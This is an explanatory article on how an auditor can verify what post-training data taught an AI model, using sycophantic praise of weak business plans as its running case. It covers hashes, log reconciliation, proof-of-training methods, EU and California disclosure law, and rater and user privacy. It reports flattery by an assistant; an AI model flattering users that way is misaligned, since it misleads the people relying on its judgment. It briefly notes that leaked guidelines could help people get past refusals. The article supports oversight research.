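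Training on these examples raised the assistant's rate of flattery about weak business plans from about 16% to about 40% in this test. The test did not establish an effect on other subjects. Some of the flattery has causes that the audit did not identify.

This wording leaves out what the company wanted. In its guidelines, the company tells raters to mark down empty praise, so it may well have included the flattering examples by accident.

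If the company had refused to retrain the model, the auditor would have had to claim less:

| Strongest test available | Wording that a positive result supports |
| --- | --- |
| Questions that the data suggests | "The assistant flatters users in the way the data led the auditor to expect." |
| Tracing | "The assistant's flattering answers are closely linked to these examples, which may have caused them." |
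| Training a small open model | "These examples can teach a model to flatter users." |
| Retraining the company's model | "These examples made this assistant flatter users more." |

A negative result needs careful wording too. If flattery had stayed at 40% without the 20,000 examples, the auditor could report only that removing them made no measurable difference. The examples might still teach flattery on their own, because the preference data or the reward model could have produced the same habit without them.

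## Checking that the records are complete and were really used

The assistant still praised about 16% of weak business plans after the company removed the 20,000 flattering examples and retrained it. The remaining flattery may come from web text, preference data, or a file that the company never handed over. So far the auditor has assumed that the million examples are all of the fine-tuning data and that the company trained on every one.

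Both assumptions can be wrong without anyone forging a document. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, assume that companies avoid outright lies to auditors because the penalties can be severe, but that they can describe questionable choices in vague terms such as "post-processing". Many omissions will also be innocent, since the person who answers the auditor's request may not know about every file. For the flattery claim, genuine records could mislead in at least these ways:

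| What the company hands over | What the auditor doesn't see |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 sample examples | An employee picked the best ones |
| All the fine-tuning and preference data | A later stage of reinforcement learning rewarded thumbs-up clicks |
| The current rater guidelines | Raters worked from last year's version, which favored warmth |
| 50,000 frank answers by experts | The company paid for them but never trained on them |
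| The raw data | A filter removed many frank answers, and the model trained on the flattering ones three times |
| AI-generated answers | The prompt that produced them included "make the user feel good about the plan" |

It is especially easy to use outdated guidelines by mistake. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model, even though the Spec is public. A missing prompt can matter just as much, as Anthropic's experiment with deleted instructions showed.

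### Inventory, hashes and samples

The auditor should first ask for an inventory of every training stage between the pre-trained model and the released one. For each stage, the inventory should list the dates, the data files, the filters, the mixing weights (how often each source appears), the version of any guidelines or grader instructions, and the prompts used to produce any AI-generated data. It should also identify the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) at the start and end of each stage. If one stage ends with checkpoint C and the next begins with checkpoint E, the auditor should ask what happened between them. The last checkpoint should be the model that customers use.

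The inventory should include abandoned runs too. Suppose the company trained ten versions of the assistant, tested them all for flattery and released the one with the best score. Every record of the released model would be genuine, but its score would partly reflect luck. Chou and colleagues studied this kind of selection in small prediction models, such as those that assess loan applicants, and argue that an audit can miss it even if the auditor has all the data and code. To catch it, they propose that companies register in advance how they will choose a model.

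A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash, that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the company gives the auditor the hashes before the audit, the auditor can later recompute them to confirm that nobody has edited the files since. The hashes don't establish that the company trained on the files, or that there are no others. Hashes received the day before the audit can reveal only edits made after that day. If the auditor receives them before training begins, they can also reveal whether the company cleaned up the data after seeing what the model learned.

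A company can also build a Merkle tree by hashing each example separately, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until a single hash is left. With a million examples, the company can prove that any one of them belongs to the dataset by revealing that example and about 20 hashes, without showing the other examples.

The auditor, not the company, should then draw the samples, and only after receiving the hashes. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes arrangements in which owners show auditors only the data they are willing to share, or run the auditors' queries for them, which makes it harder for auditors to verify their own results. The auditor also needs to sample in two directions. Picking examples from the supplied files and looking for them in the training logs can reveal data that the company never used, but it can't reveal a missing file,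 however large the sample. To find missing files, the auditor has to pick entries from the logs and ask for the matching examples.

### Reconciling the files with the logs and contracts

The auditor can also compare totals. Suppose the fine-tuning log records 6,800 updates to the model, each using 250 examples:

6,800 × 250 = 1,700,000

The company supplied only 1,000,000 examples. That doesn't mean that 700,000 are missing, because developers often train on some data more than once. If each use of an example counts as one showing, the (invented) figures look like this:

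| File named in the log | Examples supplied | Passes, according to the settings | Showings explained | Showings in the log | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors' answers | 200,000 | 2 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| Public collections | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| AI-generated answers | 300,000 | 1 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| "tone_v3" | 0 | Unknown | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
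| Total | 1,000,000 | | 1,200,000 | 1,700,000 | 500,000 |

The supplied files account for 71% of the showings. If all 20,000 flattering examples are among the contractors' answers, the model saw them 40,000 times, and flattery could make up anywhere from 2.4% to 32% of its fine-tuning:

Lowest: 40,000 / 1,700,000 ≈ 2.4%

Highest: (40,000 + 500,000) / 1,700,000 ≈ 32%

The company replies that the settings are out of date and that it used the AI-generated answers twice. This would explain 300,000 showings, but so would a second file of 300,000 examples that the auditor has never seen. If the log includes a hash for each example, the auditor can pick 100 of these showings at random and check their hashes against the supplied file. If half of the 300,000 came from a second file, it would be practically impossible for all 100 to match. If all 100 do match, the upper limit falls to 14%.

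That leaves tone_v3, where the supplier contracts can help. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems do accounting work, notes that a client's files may omit essential information, and that financial auditors also get files from third parties such as banks and customers. The nearest equivalent for training data is a data firm's invoice. Suppose a firm billed the company for 120,000 conversations rewritten in "a warmer tone". If the company used 100,000 of them twice, the invoice fits the log, but the auditor should ask what happened to the other 20,000. A filter may have removed them, and its rules would be further evidence of what the company wanted.

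The logs also come from the company, which could have left out a whole training stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends compute accounting, which means tracking what a company used its chips for, to look for models that auditors haven't seen. This is much better at finding large training runs than fine-tuning. Suppose a company pre-trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. A million fine-tuning examples of 500 tokens each contain only 0.005% as many. If compute is proportional to tokens and the company can account for its chip use to within 1%, about 200 such stages could fit within the margin of error.

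### Interviewing staff and raters

Interviews can uncover what was never logged. The auditor might interview engineers separately and ask which files the training program loaded and which runs the company abandoned. Raters can say which guidelines they had in a given month, and even those who ignored the guidelines may remember what was in them. If several raters describe a project on "warmth" that isn't in the inventory, the auditor has found a gap. It's best to choose interviewees from staff and supplier lists rather than accept the people the company proposes.

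It is uncertain how well interviews and whistleblower programs work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect both to be effective. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the effectiveness of interviews unclear because it depends on how well people can lie. Both reports are about governments that might organize a deception. Interviews would presumably work better in a company where someone forgot a file.

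If a company refuses access without adequate justification, *Frontier AI Auditing* says auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. So if the company withholds tone_v3 without good reason, the auditor should count that against the flattery claim rather than ignore the file.

Even a thorough audit of this kind requires a lot of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, and the second already includes months of work, samples of training logs and interviews across several departments. Auditors at that level still assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Someone has to check the training computation itself to avoid relying on that trust.

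### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. In the paper's own procedure, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier then makes three kinds of check.

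The first prevents the developer from inventing a convenient dataset afterward. Before training, the developer has to compute a number called a seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

The developer joins the training examples and a random number of its choice end to end, then hashes the result to get the seed. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later deletes one flattering example from the declared data, the seed changes and the resulting order no longer fits the checkpoints. A developer that trains in stages can compute a new seed for each dataset.

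The second check relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just seen. For each example it tests, the verifier calculates

memorization = average loss on unseen examples − loss on this example

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If both losses are 3.2 at one checkpoint, memorization is 0. If the example's loss is 3.0 at the next checkpoint and the average is still 3.2, memorization has jumped to 0.2, so the model probably trained on the example in between. Choi and colleagues found that testing 1% of the data this way was enough to detect when a developer had skipped even a small part of it. They put the cost at 1.3% of the original training.

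This can't reveal undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test. So the third check is to rerun short segments of training and compare the resulting weights with the reported ones. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, rerunning a segment revealed that just 5% outside data had been added. But rerunning takes a lot of compute, so the verifier has to choose the right segments, and a modest addition to a few segments would probably go undetected.

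The procedure has two other drawbacks for an audit of post-training. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training. It also requires the verifier to see the developer's data, weights and code.

### Newer methods and what they miss

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, deal with undeclared data by recording the training as it happens. For every update, their software adds a signed entry to a record in which any later edit can be detected. The entry contains hashes of the batch of examples and compressed fingerprints of the weights before and after. The software also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that the declared batch produces the declared change. A verifier can later query the record to confirm that the developer did or didn't use a particular example. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024)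 had called for research on how to prove that a developer did not use certain data.

If a developer hides undeclared data in k updates and each has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of escaping detection is 0.99^k, which is about 5% for 300 updates and 99% for one. In tests that spread the undeclared data evenly through training, the system caught nearly every addition large enough to poison a model, as judged by earlier research. Concentrated additions may matter less in practice than in theory, since one update may not teach a lasting habit. However, the examples that taught Tülu 3 to name Ai2 as its maker would all fit in one batch of 250 examples.

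The system slowed the training of a model with 2 billion weights by up to 19%. It also relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the software that signs the entries, which runs on the developer's own machines. Because the system records each batch when the model uses it, it could in principle cover reinforcement learning, but Liu and Sharma tested it only on pre-training.

Other researchers want to avoid showing the auditor any data. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for very large models. The developer publishes a hash covering the dataset, the starting weights and the training procedure. During training it also publishes hashes of intermediate results, while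 separate devices record the traffic between the developer's computers. The auditor picks steps at random, and the developer must prove that the declared data and procedure produced those results. The developer could also commit in advance to a limit on, for example, the share of examples that a public classifier flags as flattering.

They estimate that this would add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. It's still a design, with 13 open problems, and doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

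Fine-tuning is easier to verify because it involves much less computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the developer commit beforehand to the data and the course of training, including preprocessing and quotas for each source, so it could expose a hidden filter or a change in the mix of sources. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) verify the finished model's performance instead of the training process. The developer commits to the model before the auditor picks test texts, then proves how the model performs on them. This takes far less computation, but it doesn't show which data the developer used.

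All these methods miss important evidence about the developer's intentions. Rater guidelines never enter the training computation, so even a perfect proof of that computation can't establish which version the raters read. Nor can it establish which prompt produced the training data, unless the developer also proves how it generated the data. An AI grader's instructions are more promising because they are part of its input, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced a given output from a given input. Proving that a developer trained a model to follow a particular constitution or model specification is harder, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls it an open problem.

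None of these papers reports a test on a frontier model, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that no technical means of checking developers' claims about training exists today. The closest to a real trial is a demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the participants inspected one another's code and ran it on private data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the approach could be applied at scale now. That seems optimistic, since *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the trials had covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Companies can start hashing their training files and guidelines now, which would give them dated records that an auditor couldn't create a year later.

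## Arranging access despite trade secrets and privacy

An auditor cannot begin any of these checks until the company grants access to the material. A reluctant company can reasonably object that the material is a trade secret and that it contains personal information about raters and users. Both objections have some merit, but they apply to different files, and an auditor can often get the evidence without seeing the parts that need protection.

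### The case for secrecy

xAI has made the trade-secret argument at length, because it is suing to block a California law on training data. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers claim trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning them. They argue that a model's quality depends heavily on data that rivals don't have. Many developers might train on the websites of courts, for example, but one that also thinks of a less obvious source of legal texts may gain an advantage, which it loses as soon as its rivals hear of the source. A rival who knew how xAI balances text, images and audio could also skip a lot of expensive experiments.

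The motion is about datasets, but much the same argument applies to working instructions. A developer may spend years finding out which rules raters misread, and a rival can copy the resulting document in seconds. Instructions for an AI grader are probably more valuable to a thief than guidelines for human raters, because a rival can paste the instructions into its own AI grader but needs thousands of trained people to use the guidelines.

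Publishing the instructions could also help people get around a model's safeguards. Surge's leaked guidance showed which wording of a question about burglary a chatbot should refuse and which it could answer. Someone planning a burglary could find this out by trial and error, but reading the document would be faster.

The strength of these arguments depends on the material. Rater guidelines are poorly kept secrets. They have leaked from Meta, Scale and Surge, and competitors can hire the same data firms. Data mixes have leaked much less. The worry about safeguards is a good reason to black out a passage on weapons, but not to black out a rule about empty praise.

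An auditor doesn't need the company to publish anything. Under both California and federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company permanently loses a trade secret by publishing it, but can keep it while showing it to someone bound by a confidentiality agreement. An auditor could work under the same rules as xAI's employees, who, according to the company's motion, sign confidentiality provisions, can open only the datasets they need, and lose access when a project no longer requires it.

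Some risk remains, because auditors can't forget what they have read and may later work for a competitor. The contract can forbid that work for a year or two, though this would put off some of the best-qualified people. Confidential access also prevents the public from checking the auditor's reading of the documents. The company and the auditor should therefore agree beforehand that the company may remove secrets from the report but not findings. For example, "Nine of the 140 rules reward agreeing with the user" is a finding that would hardly help a competitor.

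### What the EU AI Act compels

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It must cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so preference data is within its scope.

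The template doesn't require much detail, however. Providers don't disclose the mix of sources, and they give the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". They have to name private datasets from third parties only if the public already knows about them (licensed data has its own, similarly brief entry). The Commission limited the detail to keep secret exactly how providers curate data and train their models. The template has no entry for rater guidelines or grader instructions.

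OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) shows how little an auditor investigating flattery would learn from such a document. Data made by people for post-training seems to belong under "other sources", where OpenAI wrote only that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on many tasks, with the example of professionals creating data about office work. That entry doesn't mention comparisons between answers. OpenAI also described the kinds of websites it crawled without naming any, although the Commission's notice describes that entry as a list of domain names.

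In the section on user data, OpenAI ticked "no" for training on users' interactions with GPT-5.5 and "yes" for interactions with its other products, such as ChatGPT and Codex. Presumably GPT-5.5 had no users during its training. Someone who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had used no chats.

The Commission's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

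Other parts of the Act let the Commission see much more. Article 53 and Annex XI require most providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover how they obtained and selected their training data and what they designed the model to optimize for, which is about as close as the Act comes to requiring a description of intended behavior. Article 91 lets the Commission request any further information it needs to assess a provider's compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission's power to enforce these rules took effect on August 2, 2026.

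Neither article mentions preference data, rater guidelines or grader instructions, but Article 91 is broad enough to cover all three if they bear on a duty under the Act. That condition could be hard to meet in the flattery case, because the Act doesn't require an assistant to be frank. The Commission would have to connect the flattery to another duty, such as the one requiring providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The officials and experts involved must keep trade secrets confidential. An auditor working for a customer or a newspaper can't use these powers.

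### What California's AB 2013 compels

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 2022. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, training includes fine-tuning, so the law covers post-training data. Both this version and the amended one in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025) list the same 12 documentation topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and any data cleaning and its purpose.

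Two of the topics are relevant to a model's intended behavior. A developer must describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and it must give the types of labels in any labeled data. A record of which answer a rater preferred is a label, so a developer arguably has to disclose that it used such records. But it doesn't have to reveal which answers the raters preferred, and none of the topics covers rater guidelines or grader instructions.

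The law requires only a "high-level summary". The law firm ECJ notes that legislators substituted this phrase for "description of each dataset", recognizing that a developer's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of its systems in five short paragraphs. It lists "human trainers" among the sources but doesn't mention labels. Its only information on data cleaning is that OpenAI uses a variety of techniques to improve performance and accuracy. Anthropic's disclosure addresses each topic separately, but the law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither company identifies specific datasets.

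| Legal power | Who gets the information | Preference data | Rater guidelines | Grader instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU public summary | Everyone | In general terms | No | No |
| EU information requests | The Commission | Yes, if relevant to a duty under the Act | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU model evaluations | The Commission and its experts | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly, though source code may contain them |
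| California's AB 2013 | Everyone | In general terms, including types of labels | No | No |

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general on December 29, 2025, and published a brief disclosure of its own the next day as a precaution. It then asked the court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. PPC Land (2026) gives a detailed account of the order, which deals with three arguments.

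The first concerns private property, which the US Constitution forbids the government to take for public use without compensation. xAI argued that a trade secret is property, that its value depends on keeping others out, and that forced publication therefore takes it. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI hadn't alleged that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive, and it had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company can't easily prove that it has a secret without describing it, but it can ask a court to keep the description under seal, so Bernal's objection doesn't end xAI's case.

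xAI's second argument is that California is compelling it to speak. Bernal decided that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. The law therefore has to advance a substantial interest directly and go no further than necessary. Strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, would have required a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Bernal found it implausible that the summaries would be useless to every consumer, but he had too little evidence to decide whether the law goes too far. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, which isn't enough to suspend a law.

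The third argument, that the law is too vague, did badly because xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. As Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports, the judges heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. The district court has paused its proceedings in the meantime, so the March order is the latest ruling and AB 2013 remains in force. It sets no penalties of its own, and Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out that it has no exemption for trade secrets either. The state would probably have to enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

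On appeal, xAI argues that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting the state, compares the summaries to food ingredient labels and says nobody has to hand over datasets, algorithms or source code. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed constitutional test to laws that give the public accurate information about products. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of AI researchers told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data.

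Both sides seem to expect too much of these summaries, since it is hard to see what a rival could copy from OpenAI's five paragraphs or what a researcher could assess with them. The decision matters to auditors mainly because it could affect what legislators try next. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. If California can't require even a high-level summary, a law that made companies publish their rater guidelines would have little chance of being upheld. A law that required confidential inspection might do better, since it wouldn't make companies tell the public anything or give their secrets to competitors. Bernal distinguished between making a company address the public and making it report to the government, though he wasn't ruling on an inspection law.

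### Inspecting OpenAI's data under court supervision

xAI's motion also cites a 2024 order in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case brought by authors in California, as evidence that courts recognize training data as a trade secret. But the case is also a good example of outsiders inspecting such data. Under the terms OpenAI and the authors agreed on, the authors' lawyers and experts could examine the data in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement, show identification and leave their phones and cameras outside. They could take notes by hand or on a separate computer, but couldn't copy any of the training data into them.

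The New York Times and other newspapers inspected OpenAI's training data in their own copyright case in New York. OpenAI gave them two virtual machines, which are simulated computers, for running searches and saving the results. In a November 2024 letter to the court, the newspapers' lawyers reported that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased the results saved on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the experts had to redo a lot of work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine that the newspapers had requested, and denied that any files had been lost.

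An auditor could borrow most of this arrangement. The loss of the results is a reason to keep search results somewhere that neither side can alter alone. A newspaper can mostly determine whether its articles are in the data by using a program that looks for matching text, but an auditor looking for flattery also needs embeddings, an AI model to read the examples, and enough computing power to run both inside the room. It's better to agree on the software before the visit, because the company will want to check it.

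An auditor can still count and describe flattering answers under the ban on copying. But the newspapers could turn to a judge when something went wrong. In a voluntary audit, the contract has to name someone to settle disputes, or the company can end an argument by closing the room to the auditor.

### The privacy of raters

An auditor can usually work with codes for raters and data firms instead of names. Suppose raters choose the flattering answer in 60% of comparisons. They may all have a slight preference for flattery. Alternatively, three-quarters of them may be indifferent, while the rest choose flattery 90% of the time:

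0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 90% = 60%

If everyone in the second group works for one data firm, the auditor should ask what that firm told them. To test for social bias, the auditor also needs details such as raters' countries, ages or political views.

Those details can identify people even without names. Imagine a pool of 10,000 raters, of whom 5% live in Kenya, 2% have trained as nurses and 10% work mainly at night. If these traits are unrelated, the expected number of raters with all three is:

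10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 1

If rater records list country, occupation and working hours together, anyone who knows a Kenyan nurse who rates chatbots at night could probably find that nurse's answers. The auditor should ask for one trait at a time, or for broad categories such as "East Africa", unless the audit question depends on a combination of traits.

Codes also don't protect raters from their own employer, who knows which code belongs to whom. This matters if the audit might reveal that a rater ignored the guidelines or used a chatbot to do the work, which data firms have already dismissed people for. The company should agree not to use the audit's findings to discipline individual raters. Some companies will resist this, but raters who expect to be punished have a reason to hide what they did.

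Interviewing raters is also difficult because they may have agreed to keep their work confidential. xAI's motion describes confidentiality provisions under which every part of the development process is non-public and employees may use what they know only to develop xAI's models. A tutor who described the guidelines to an auditor might well be violating those provisions, even if the auditor published nothing. US trade-secret law protects people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. But most auditors are neither, and behavior such as flattering users usually isn't illegal.

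The company therefore has to release raters from these promises in writing, for conversations with this auditor. If a data firm employs the raters, it has to sign too. The release should reach the raters directly and well before any interviews, since a contractor is unlikely to take an auditor's word that they are free to talk.

### The privacy of users

Preference data can also contain conversations that users thought were private. In the report on Project Lily, Cox found that OpenAI's contractors sometimes read whole conversations. They don't see usernames, but a panel above the prompt sometimes summarizes the user's earlier requests to ChatGPT and, in some cases, includes where the user may live. In some prompts, the user asks ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

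OpenAI passes the conversations through a filter that removes personal information, but acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too much or too little. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 conversations in a dataset of 200,000 contain identifying information, and the filter catches 97% of them, leaving 300. An auditor who copied the whole dataset would have all 300, while one who read 1,000 random conversations in a secure room would see one or two on average.

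Filtering also removes evidence. A rater may have chosen a soothing answer because the panel showed that the user had recently lost a parent. Without that detail, the choice looks like a preference for empty comfort. The auditor could ask the company to replace personal details with general ones, such as "the user is grieving", instead of deleting them. Someone at the company would have to write the replacements or check ones written by an AI model, so this is practical only for a small sample.

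A company that already shows user conversations to hundreds of contractors can't plausibly refuse to show an auditor a few. Still, every extra reader adds some risk, and users who allowed OpenAI to train on their chats didn't necessarily agree to an audit. In the New York copyright litigation, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. An auditor studying flattery should need far fewer conversations, and can often use prompts written by contractors or the auditor instead.

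### Comparing forms of restricted access

| Form of access | What it hides | What evidence it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pseudonyms | The names of raters and users | The auditor can't contact anyone or check that each code is a different person |
| Aggregate statistics | Individual records | The auditor misses rare patterns, exact wording and anything the company didn't count |
| Queries run by the developer | All records except the results | The auditor can't be sure that the company searched the whole dataset |
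| Secure room | Nothing in the files shown to the auditor, but the data stays inside | The auditor has less time and fewer tools, and others can't easily repeat the analysis |
| Protected interviews | Who said what | The company can't respond to details, and readers can't judge the source |

Aggregate statistics can reveal an individual rater's preferences. Suppose the company reports that 12 of the 31 raters in one office usually prefer flattering answers, and later reports that 11 of the 30 who joined before May do. Anyone who knows which rater joined in May can work out that rater's preference by subtraction. The company can prevent this by adding a small random error to every count. An error of up to five either way would hide one rater's preference and barely affect a count of 6,000 out of 10,000. But it would make the figures for a single office almost useless, and an auditor looks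 for minority preferences in small groups like this.

If the developer runs the auditor's queries itself, more of the data stays private, but the auditor has to trust the developer more. The auditor sends a search, such as "count the answers that praise a plan without naming a weakness", and the developer returns a number. The search shows the developer what the auditor suspects, so it helps to send many at once, including some on unrelated subjects. The developer could also mislead the auditor by running the searches on a cleaned-up copy of the data.

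Combining the query with a short visit to a secure room makes such cheating much harder. Say the company reports that 2,000 of its million fine-tuning examples are flattering, or 0.2%. The auditor then reads 500 examples, chosen at random after the company has fixed the files by giving the auditor their hashes. If the company's figure is right, the auditor should find about one flattering answer:

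500 × 0.002 = 1

If the company's count were right, the chance of finding 10 examples of flattery in a random sample of 500 would be about one in ten million. Either the company didn't search the real data properly, or it and the auditor count flattery differently. The auditor can rule out the second explanation by running the company's search on the same 500 examples. The whole check takes about a day of reading and exposes 0.05% of the data.

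In protected interviews, the auditor keeps interviewees' names secret and reports only claims that at least two people made separately or that a document supports. This rule will exclude some true claims, especially those that only one person was in a position to know about.

### A staged request

The auditor of the flattery claim doesn't need a million examples on the first day. A company will find it easier to agree to a series of small requests, each with a stated reason:

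1. **Guidelines and an inventory.** The auditor asks for every version of the rater guidelines and grader instructions used in training, and a list of training stages and files with their hashes. Most of this contains no personal information, and the company can replace any real conversations that appear as examples. It can also black out passages on subjects such as weapons, as long as it says what they are about.
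2. **Scores and statistics.** The company has its reward model and AI graders score the auditor's matched flattering and frank answers. This exposes no user's chats and no rater's choices. The company also supplies totals from the preference data, broken down by data firm.
3. **Searches and interviews.** The company runs the auditor's searches over the fine-tuning and preference data, and the auditor checks the results against a small random sample in a secure room. Interviews with raters can take place at the same time.
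4. **Raw data for a specific question.** The auditor states in writing what the question is, why the earlier material can't answer it, and how many records it will take.

The file tone_v3 appeared in the training log but not among the files the company supplied, and the auditor wants to know whether it teaches the assistant to praise weak plans. A random sample of 300 examples will probably reveal a pattern that occurs in 1% of the file, so the auditor asks for 300 examples instead of the whole file. The auditor requests users' conversations last, and only if the question is about what users wrote, such as whether people in distress gave more thumbs-up clicks to answers that agreed with them.

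An auditor who works in stages and opens the raw data only to pursue a suspicion will miss problems that nobody suspected, like the habits Tülu 3 learned from harmless-looking math problems. The random sample in the third stage helps, but it is small. If the company is unwilling to show more of its real data, the auditor can ask it to start with AI-generated examples, which are usually the least private part of the collection and may well be the largest.

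The company could also use the time between stages to tidy up its files, which is why the hashes belong in the first request.
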